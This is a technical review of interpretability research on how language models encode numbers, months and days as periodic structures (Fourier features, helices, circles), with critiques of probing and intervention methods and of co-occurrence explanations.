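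The base also matters. For six-digit addition, probes were perfect at T = 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and at T = 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks were at arbitrary frequencies and probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into additions modulo 3 and 5, but 16 is not a product of smaller coprime numbers. This explanation seems incomplete, because the parity of a base-16 sum depends only on the parity of its inputs, so the network could have learned parity on its own. It is unclear why it did not.

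### Were earlier studies wrong to rely on spectra?

Fu and colleagues say on their project page that earlier work often conflated spectral peaks with separable classes. This criticism is fair for some claims. For example, Zhou and colleagues argued that GPT-J and Phi-2 use Fourier features to add. They based this on peaks in the layers' outputs and on the models' mistakes, since 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. They did not remove any frequencies from these two models.

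Their filtering experiments on the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, however, showed that the model depends on these waves, which a residue probe could not have shown. Nanda and colleagues also removed Fourier frequencies. How often each token appears is unlikely to explain their peaks, because every number was about equally common in the training pairs.

In all eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed, spectral peaks came with readable remainders. This did not hold for the LSTM, the models trained on resampled numbers, and the frequency count, and it held only partly for the word vectors. A peak at period 10 in a large language model therefore usually comes with a readable last digit, but an analyst can check this in minutes and has little reason to assume it.

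### Information a model has but may not use

A probe can detect information that the model has no use for. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this with models trained on data where a linguistic property could not help with the task. The paper suggests that some of this information comes from pretrained word embeddings, which contain it before training on the task begins. Number embeddings have the same problem, since a language model might store a number's last digit to predict prices or dates but add numbers in some other way.

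Control tasks from probing research carry over only partly to numbers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes these tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced and which a probe can solve only by memorising. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When each number has one embedding and the test numbers don't appear in training, the probe has no way to learn the test labels, so the control task adds nothing. It becomes useful for hidden states, where the same number occurs in many sentences. If training and test sentences share numbers, a probe can memorise each number's remainder, so the analyst should split the data by number.

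Accuracy also stops being informative when it is close to 100%, as it is for most pretrained models at T = 10. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts a case where accuracy was 97.5% on a real task and 91.9% on its control. The description length, the amount of data needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 kilobits for the control. Description length could also show which of two models makes the last digit easier to read.

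*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing the information that a probe decodes. For remainders modulo T, the differences between class averages span at most T − 1 directions. To test the last digit (T = 10), an analyst could remove nine directions, refit the probe to check that it can no longer decode the digit, and compare the loss in arithmetic accuracy with the effect of removing nine random directions.

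Fu and colleagues tested this less directly by fine-tuning two of their models on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. Separable remainders may have helped, but resampling also removed everything else the model could have learned about numbers from context, including their size. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* comes closer to testing the periodic structure itself, and reports that strengthening the sinusoidal pattern in a model's number representations can reduce its arithmetic errors.

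## Fitting circles and helices to hidden states and testing them by intervention

To test whether a language model uses periodic number representations to add, researchers can choose a few periods in advance, fit waves with those periods to the hidden states, and replace the hidden states with the fitted vectors. If the model still gives the right answers, the fit has kept the information the later layers need.

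In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) applied this method to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have six to eight billion parameters. The test problems were all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three models have a single token for each of these numbers and sums. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

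### Choosing the periods and fitting the helix

The first three periods, 2, 5 and 10, came from peaks in a DFT of GPT-J's vectors for 360 consecutive numbers after its first layer. With one more number, the peak at period 2 disappeared. A DFT of an odd number of inputs has no frequency with a period of exactly 2, but leakage should only lower the peak's magnitude by about a third, so its disappearance is somewhat puzzling. Fitting a wave of period 2 directly avoids the problem, because regression works for any number of inputs.

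Kantamneni and Tegmark added period 100 because the low frequencies were strong and people write numbers in base 10. This period has less support than the others because it does not divide 360 and low frequencies also reflect a number's size. The hidden states clearly encoded size, since their first principal component rose almost linearly from 0 to 99. Over the longer range this component jumped at 100, so they used only numbers below 100.

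They modelled the hidden state for the number a as a generalised helix, a line plus a circle for each period:

$$h(a) = C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right)^T.$$

Each column of C is a direction in the residual stream. The fit has four steps for each layer:

1. Record the residual stream at the token for a, for every a from 0 to 99.
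2. Reduce these vectors to 100 principal components.
3. Predict the components from the functions in B(a) by linear regression.
4. Map the coefficients back to the full residual stream, which gives C.

The second step loses no information here because the model has not yet processed b at this token, so a fixed prompt gives only 100 distinct vectors. The formula has no constant term. Anyone who reuses it should add one, because a averages 49.5 while the principal components average 0.

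### Eight functions, not nine

With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, B(a) has eight usable functions rather than nine, because sin πa is 0 for every whole number a. The "circle" of period 2 is therefore just two points. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a negligible coefficient for this sine but still counted nine parameters. I'd leave the column out, because software returns tiny rounding errors instead of exact zeros, and a regression may fit them.

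The line and the circle of period 100 also overlap. Over 0 to 99,

$$\sum_{a=0}^{99} a\,\sin\frac{2\pi a}{100} = -50\cot\frac{\pi}{100} \approx -1591.$$

The sine averages 0, so its covariance with a is −15.9. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 28.9 and 0.71, gives a correlation of −0.78. For every other wave in the fit, the absolute correlation with a is at most 0.08.

This overlap doesn't change the fitted vectors, so it doesn't affect the results of putting them back into the model. But it makes the split between "line" and "slow circle" uncertain, because a change in one coefficient can largely offset a change in the other. The standard errors of both are about 60% larger than they would be without the overlap. In GPT-J, the fitted directions were all roughly perpendicular except for these two.

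A good fit by the slow functions is also weak evidence for a period of 100. The line and the period-100 circle together would explain about 82% of the variance of a random walk with 100 steps, which has no period. The walk's first principal component is half a wave, which the line and the sine reproduce almost exactly, and its second is the period-100 cosine. GPT-J's vectors also resemble such a walk in that the distance between two numbers' vectors keeps growing with their difference up to 99, but more slowly than linearly. If the vectors lay only on a circle of period 100, the distance would shrink once the difference passed 50.

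To test continuity, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, then projected those numbers onto it. The held-out numbers landed about where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95, but any smooth curve would pass this test. Numbers above 99 would better distinguish a circle from a line, since only a circle returns to its start, but GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

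### Patching the fitted vectors into the model

To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on a prompt with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the hidden state for a′ with the fitted vector for a. They then measured how much the logit for a + b rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. The table shows the highest average across GPT-J's layers for addition and five other tasks.

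| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Waves without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial of degree nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| 1.5 × a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

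For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the actual vector, compared with 73% for the principal components, even though nine principal components always retain more variance than any eight functions of a. The helix therefore keeps more of what the later layers use. It also beat the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it by patching in vectors for the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect.

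The other comparisons are less informative. A polynomial of degree nine has at most eight turning points, while a wave of period 10 has 19 over this range. The polynomial therefore can't encode the last digit, and almost any fit that does would perform better. Results were only slightly worse without the line, which they take as a sign that the model mainly uses the waves to add. But the period-100 sine can approximate much of the line, so a test of whether a number's size matters should remove both.

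The scores for *a* modulo 2 hardly test parity. The polynomial explains less than 1% of an even-odd pattern, yet it scores 0.88, compared with 0.98 for the actual vector. Most of the score probably reflects something other than parity, such as the patch raising the logits of both possible answers.

The principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number representations may have further structure.

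Baselines with equal parameter counts would show whether these particular waves matter. Every fit could keep the line and the period-100 circle, which are three functions, and add five others:

| Five added functions | What a win for the published helix would show |
|---|---|
| Cosine of period 2, circles of periods 5 and 10 | (the published helix) |
| Cosine of period 4, circles of periods 3 and 7 | Decimal periods matter |
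| First five powers of the last digit | Waves describe the digit better than its size does |
| Five leading principal components of the remainder | Variance alone does not explain the effect |

A full lookup table for the last digit needs nine functions, the five above plus two each for circles of periods 2.5 and 3⅓. If adding these four closed most of the gap to the actual vector, the model would be storing the digit more like a lookup table than like two circles and a parity direction.

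### A helix for the sum

GPT-J has to combine the two numbers by the time it reaches the equals sign. There, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the same functions to a + b. At some layers, patching in this fit restored more of the answer than patching in 27 principal components. They propose that the model adds in three stages:

| Stage | Components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the helices for a and b to the equals sign | 11 attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 | Most of their effect passes through later MLPs |
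| Build the helix for a + b | MLPs 14 to 18, possibly with 4 heads | The sum's helix fits their outputs better with each layer |
| Turn the helix into an answer | MLPs 19 to 27 and 5 heads | More of their effect goes directly to the logits |

These 20 heads, out of 448, account for 84% of the effect of patching all heads. Eleven of the 28 MLP layers account for 95% of the effect of all MLPs. The model could answer 80% of the prompts using 1% of the neurons, with every other neuron set to its average activation. The inputs to that 1% followed waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods. Replacing the inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance.

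The evidence for the order of these stages is good, but it does not distinguish the Clock algorithm, which adds angles by multiplying waves, from other methods. A model that represents its answer the way it represents other numbers will have a helix for a + b, whether it multiplied waves, averaged points on a circle or looked up the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the multiplication. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sum's helix also had a weaker effect, and they suspect this model partly uses other methods.

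Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because adding along a line would require too much precision. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, but for sums up to 100, adding two positions along it gave the correct answer in under 20% of cases, while GPT-J itself was right in over 80%. Even with that fit, the typical error is 1.6 for each number, which is too large for exact addition.

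GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Its wrong answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The low answers were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, as would be expected if the model were missing carries. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore attribute the errors to the last stage, where the logits rise and fall with period 10 and slightly favour smaller numbers.

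### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles without choosing a period first. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, they found one group in which the days of the week formed a circle, another for the months and a third for the years of the 20th century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

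The next test used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, while Llama 3 8B got 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions right. GPT-2's accuracy was close to chance even though its hidden states also contain circles, so a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues reduced the hidden states at the day's token to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map them to a circle. They then moved the state to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state.

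The probe's success is weak evidence for a circle when there are only seven days. After centring, seven average vectors span at most six dimensions. If the five components covered five of these, a linear map could reproduce on average 83% of the variance of a circle with the days in random order. With 12 months, the figure would be 45%. The plots are better evidence for days, because the components showed them in calendar order, which is one of 360 possible circular orders.

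The circle usually did better than patching in the five principal components, but the comparison was uneven because the circular intervention averaged away everything else, including any other trace of the original day, while the baseline left the rest unchanged. A more convincing test used the plane that the autoencoder had found in Mistral's layer 8 without using these prompts. In that layer, the plane worked nearly as well as the trained probe, with an average logit difference of −2.01 compared with −2.58 (lower is better). When applied to layer 6, the plane still reached −2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had almost no effect.

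### Adding months in base 10

Intervening at the day's token changes the input to the calculation, which would change the answer under any method of addition. The result therefore does not show that the model adds by moving around the circle.

Llama 3.1 8B apparently computes "six months after August" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, as Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. Using low-dimensional subspaces trained for their causal effect, they found that the inputs combine at the last token in layer 18. They found a circle of months at the month's own token, but could not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

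They also exchanged hidden states between tasks. When they put the state from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the sum, or exactly 100 more, in over 60% of cases. Sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both mean March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12. Even for month questions the model had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October (where the correct sum is 30), the exchange produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

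Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on addition to find waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and could also use these probes to steer answers about months, days and hours. However, they had to enlarge the waves tenfold, which suggests that other directions carry some of the same information.

### Seven points or a continuous circle

A fitted circle also includes positions between the data points. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's vector towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented time continuously.

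Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then changed the day's vector in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not by the angle on this circle.

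In another test, Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the circle in equal steps from layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Part of this pattern comes from the logits of the words for the days, but a weaker version remained after they excluded those words. Intervening at one of the seven days is therefore safer than intervening between them. Numbers may behave the same way, and leaving out numbers that end in 3 doesn't rule this out, because it only tests other whole numbers.

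### Neurons as narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, explain arithmetic as the work of many simple rules rather than a single algorithm. They studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain why their account differs from the Clock. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's performance on each operation. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active in subtraction when the result was between 150 and 180, and others responded when the first number was even.

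They defined several types of rule and assigned a neuron to a type if its most activating prompts overlapped enough with the prompts that matched the rule. This classified 91% of the important neurons. When they removed all neurons of one type, accuracy on matching prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule slightly raises the correct answer's logit.

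Researchers at Anthropic reached a related conclusion in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum. Another worked like an entry in an addition table, responding when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and making answers that ended in 5 more likely.

The helix explains why eight functions of *a* can replace the hidden state, even for numbers left out of the fit. Narrow rules better explain why removing certain neurons affects some prompts more than others, and why a neuron may respond to only one range of results. Both accounts explain answers that are off by exactly 10, since a model can get the last digit right and the approximate size wrong.

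Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism, but some of their rules are themselves periodic. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 in the sum and is active only near its peaks will respond to certain last digits, so it could be classified as following a rule about remainders.

### When a lookup table computes a wave

The two accounts can also describe the same calculation at different levels. Suppose a layer has 25 neurons, one for each combination of a modulo 5 and b modulo 5. Each neuron is active only for its own combination and writes the vector

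$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{5},\ \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{5}\right).$$

The layer is a lookup table, but its output is exactly the circle of period 5 that the Clock algorithm would produce, so no test of the output on whole numbers could distinguish the lookup table from the Clock algorithm.

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B whose removal lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the plane of its own period. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In one neuron of period 5, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. The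 outputs of the neurons in each group add up to a vector that points to the angle of the sum.

This supports a combined account for layer 18 of one model, but does not cover every rule that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Two measurements would help classify other neurons:

- **Activity over a longer range.** A neuron that follows a wave of period 100 and is active for sums from 150 to 180 should also be active from 50 to 80. A neuron for a single range should not.
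- **The two-dimensional DFT of its activations.** A neuron that responds only to last digits 6 and 9 has equal power at every combination of the frequencies that repeat every ten numbers. A Clock neuron has most of its power at one period.

### Tests in newer models

Most of the 2026 intervention studies used older models. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and Gupta and colleagues added Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. These studies refine the interpretation of earlier results but add little about how widely those results hold. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work that found sinusoidal number representations across model families and predicted arithmetic accuracy from how closely a model's output representation followed the sinusoids.

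The evidence from Gemma 4-12B is less favourable to the helix. *Beyond the Readout* found that the Fourier directions accounted for less than half of the causal effect in that model. Tokenization may also limit how far the result extends. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma 2 9B, which tokenizes each digit separately, must first combine the digits. A replication in such a model would have to fit the helix at the last digit and compare the result with an untrained network.

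## Tracing circles and waves to the statistics of the training text

GPT-2 places the months on a circle but can't calculate with them, and Llama 3.1 8B has a similar circle but adds months in base 10. The circles therefore probably didn't develop for arithmetic. They more likely come from the training text, where January appears near February more often than near July. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that a simple word model turns this pattern into a circle, and argue that the pattern also produces the circles in large language models.

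### From word counts to vectors

The proof concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word purely from how often words appear close together. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and $P_i$ the frequency of word i. The normalised co-occurrence matrix has the entries

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

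An entry is 0 when two words appear together as often as their frequencies predict and 2/3 when they appear together twice that often, and it never exceeds 2.

Karkada and others had shown that training word2vec is roughly equivalent to choosing the vectors whose inner products best match this matrix. The best d-dimensional vectors use the matrix's d strongest eigenvectors. Each coordinate of a word's vector is that word's entry in one of these eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

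Suppose the matrix entry for two months depends only on how many months apart they are, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. The entries for the twelve months then form a circulant block, whose eigenvectors are the DFT waves. If the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the matrix, the principal components of the month vectors must be sines and cosines.

### The size of each wave

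The symmetry determines the shapes of the waves but not their sizes. Those depend on the kernel, the function C that gives the matrix entry for each distance. In English Wikipedia, the kernel for months falls roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues place the year on the interval from −1 to 1, so a distance of 1 is half a year. They then add up the contributions of all years, because "April" near "January" may refer to the next April or the previous one:

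$$C(\Delta) = \sum_{m} e^{-|\Delta+2m|/\sigma}.$$

The width σ sets how quickly the association fades. The n-th harmonic, which makes n turns per year, has the amplitude

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}.$$

At σ = 1, the association with each occurrence of a month falls by a factor of e over six months. The power is the squared amplitude, so the first harmonic has

$$\frac{1+4\pi^2}{1+\pi^2} = \frac{40.5}{10.9} \approx 3.7$$

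times the power of the second. This formula assumes infinitely many points on the circle. For twelve months, the power is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+q^2-2q\cos(2\pi n/12)}, \qquad q = e^{-1/(6\sigma)},$$

which lowers the ratio to 3.5. The resulting shares at σ = 1 are:

| Harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of power | 61% | 17% | 9% | 6% | 5% | 2% |

A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows a circle. The third component belongs to the second harmonic and bends the circle into a saddle shape.

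The twelve-month formula is the same as the spectrum of the smooth surrogate described earlier, with q in place of ρ. As with phantom oscillations, the waves follow from smoothness, but Karkada and colleagues also give a measurable reason for the smoothness.

### Ranges with two ends

Years do not form a cycle, and 2020 is not next to 1700. With an exponential kernel on a range with two ends, the principal components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. Solving the equations of Karkada and colleagues for σ = 1, where the whole range again has length 2, gives:

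| Component | Shape | Cycles over the range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sine | 0.65 | 45% |
| 2 | Cosine | 1.05 | 20% |
| 3 | Sine | 1.56 | 9% |
| 4 | Cosine | 2.02 | 6% |

Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The first two components produce a curve that resembles an unfinished circle. Later components add smaller, faster bends that researchers call ripples, so a ripple does not imply that the concept is periodic.

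The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the symmetry breaks down there. The kinks support the theory because a curve that came from the arithmetic of year numbers should not bend at those dates.

The theory also explains why linear probes recover years so well even though the years lie on a curve. A sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, and the probe's squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components it uses.

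### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rippled curves also appear for quantities that no word in the text represents. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, although it receives tokens rather than individual characters.

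For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 2. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these averages, which formed a twisting curve. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up by T-Tech, reports features in open models that, like those in Haiku, each respond most strongly around one position in the line.

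Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as a compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take too many dimensions, while a single direction would not separate the counts well enough. A curve that bends through only a few dimensions keeps nearby counts distinguishable.

The co-occurrence theory applies to this curve only by analogy, because the model computes the count by adding up token lengths rather than looking it up as a word. Many attention heads each contribute part of the curve. The curve also differs from the theory in its details. An exponential kernel puts at most about 91% of the variance in six components, however wide it is. Features for higher counts respond to wider ranges, so the similarity of two counts depends on their size as well as their difference.

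The evidence that the model uses this curve is much stronger than the equivalent evidence for most circles of months. Removing the leading components had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

### How well the theory fits real models

Karkada and colleagues calculated word vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They used the eigenvectors of M directly instead of training word2vec, so the match with theory confirms that the months' block is close to circulant but does not separately test what training does. Their theorem also assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, but about half of the Wikipedia matrix's eigenvalues are negative. They report that the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their overall scale.

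Language models provide a more independent test. In Gemma 2 2B, the representations of the months formed a circle in calendar order when the prompt was "The month of the year is" followed by a month. When the prompt was only the word "May", its representation lay off the circle in every layer, presumably because "may" is usually a verb. With the full prompt, May moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers. The model thus uses context to correct a distortion that would remain in a fixed word vector.

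Gemma's vectors are also similar for years that share their last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, which the theory does not predict. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into digits, so a DFT over the years could show peaks at periods 10 and 100 that come from the tokenizer rather than from how often years appear together.

### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

Months can still form a circle in the embeddings after the information about how often they appear together is removed. Karkada and colleagues removed it by setting $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, which turns the months' block of M into zeros. They describe this as removing all sentences that mention two months, but deleting those sentences would also change the counts of other words. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the inner products of their vectors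 came close to the removed entries.

The other words in the vocabulary make this possible. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August", so these words also carry information about the time of year. Suppose word i is most common at time $t_i$, and its probability at time t is

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr),$$

where g is highest at 0 and averages 0 over the year. If two words are independent once the time is known, averaging over the year gives

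$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\bigl(1+K(t_i-t_j)\bigr),$$

where K depends only on the difference between the two words' times. The entire set of seasonal words is then circulant, provided their times are evenly spaced.

For example, suppose K is a cosine and there are N seasonal words, including the twelve months. The yearly wave then has an eigenvalue proportional to N, while the block of months alone has one proportional to 12. With 1,000 seasonal words, the removed block is only 1.2% as strong as the whole pattern. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps the strongest patterns, and these fill in the removed block.

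Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This comparison favors the seasonal words, because the researchers identified them by how their vectors related to those of the months. Randomly chosen words, a fairer control, also reduced the error as more were added, but more slowly.

The result also means that checking how often the items appear together is not enough to rule out an origin in the text. Fu and colleagues gave a model only one number at a time and found that number embeddings also depend partly on the surrounding words.

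### Months, chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from cycles to other groups. If a group acts on a set of words without changing their co-occurrence matrix, the coordinates of the word vectors are entries of the group's irreducible representations. For a cyclic group, these entries are the DFT waves.

They first repeated the analysis of the months on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The average entry at each distance explained 87% of the variance in the months' matrix, compared with about 8% expected for random entries. After being rotated to align with the data, the predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the measured ones, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. Without filtering out "may" as a verb, the similarity was only 0.90.

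As in the Wikipedia study, Storan and colleagues calculated both the predicted and the measured vectors from the same matrix, so the 0.96 shows how close that matrix is to circulant. The two eigenvalues for the yearly wave would be equal if the matrix were exactly circulant, but they were 2.17 and 1.59, which stretches the circle into an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide. The first harmonic had 2.3 times the power of the second. An exponential kernel would give this ratio if associations faded by a factor of e in just under two months, but an exponential fits poorly on the diagonal of the matrix, which also affects the ratio.

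The second case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. Together they form a group of 24 elements in which the order of operations matters. Averaging the matrix over this group kept 82.2% of its variance, compared with 83.0% for transposition alone. Adding inversion requires minor chords to relate to each other as major chords do, which removes seven parameters with almost no loss of variance.

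The strongest wave turned by 150° per semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns the wave by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. This makes chords a fifth apart neighbours, and the plane shows the circle of fifths from music theory. The predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the vectors calculated from the chorales and 0.91 in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, although the researchers picked the layer where this structure was particularly strong.

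Their third case reinterprets a finding by Berdnikov and Liokumovich, who reported in 2026 that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the principal components should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the ordinary coordinates x, y and z, which form the sphere. Five harmonics of degree 2 should follow, then seven of degree 3.

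Five of seven models had components in roughly this order. In Mistral Large 2, the degree-1 prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the activations, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. For degree 2, the figures were 0.73 and 0.17. The higher harmonics don't need a separate mechanism, because any similarity that depends on the angle will produce some of them unless it is a constant plus a multiple of the angle's cosine.

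It is less clear whether the models learned the positions of objects in the sky from co-occurrence. Storan and colleagues found a weaker spherical pattern in four old astronomy books, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. However, they chose these four from 24 books because objects close together in the sky also tended to appear together in the text. Only about one of the 24 would pass this test by chance, so the pattern is probably real, but the comparison with shuffled positions does not account for the selection. They found no such relation in text8. Their simulations suggest that matching the language model's accuracy would take 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books. A model could also have learned the positions from star catalogues.

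### What co-occurrence cannot explain

Pair counts predict no circles for the modulo 113 network. In the full addition table, every number appears with every other equally often, both as a pair of inputs and as an input with an answer, so all entries of M are 0. Using a random 30% of the table adds only noise. The network could only have learned its waves from how the two inputs and the answer relate. An analyst can calculate M before training to check whether pair counts alone could explain a spectrum.

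An exponential kernel cannot produce the peaks at period 10 seen in language models, because its spectrum falls steadily. The theorem allows such a peak if numbers ten apart appear together unusually often, but Karkada and colleagues measured kernels only for months and years. Token frequencies alone can also produce these peaks.

Karkada and colleagues suggest that the principles behind such geometry are largely independent of architecture. With numbers, this is more true of the Fourier peaks than of readable remainders, which the LSTM of Fu and colleagues lacked.

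Even a complete explanation of where the geometry comes from would not show whether later layers use it, because the co-occurrence matrix is the same whether a model calculates with its circle or ignores it.

One could test the theory of the circle's origin by replacing each month name, with probability 1/4, with the name of the month half a year away, and training a language model on the altered text. If the months are about equally frequent, the theory predicts that all odd harmonics in the month embeddings lose three quarters of their power while the even ones stay the same. The second harmonic would then be stronger than the first, whether the original ratio of first to second was 3.5 or 2.3, and the leading components would go around the circle twice per year. (Replacing half of the names would not be a useful test, because opposite months would become interchangeable.) If the months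 instead kept their original spectrum, pairwise co-occurrence could not be the main source of their circle.
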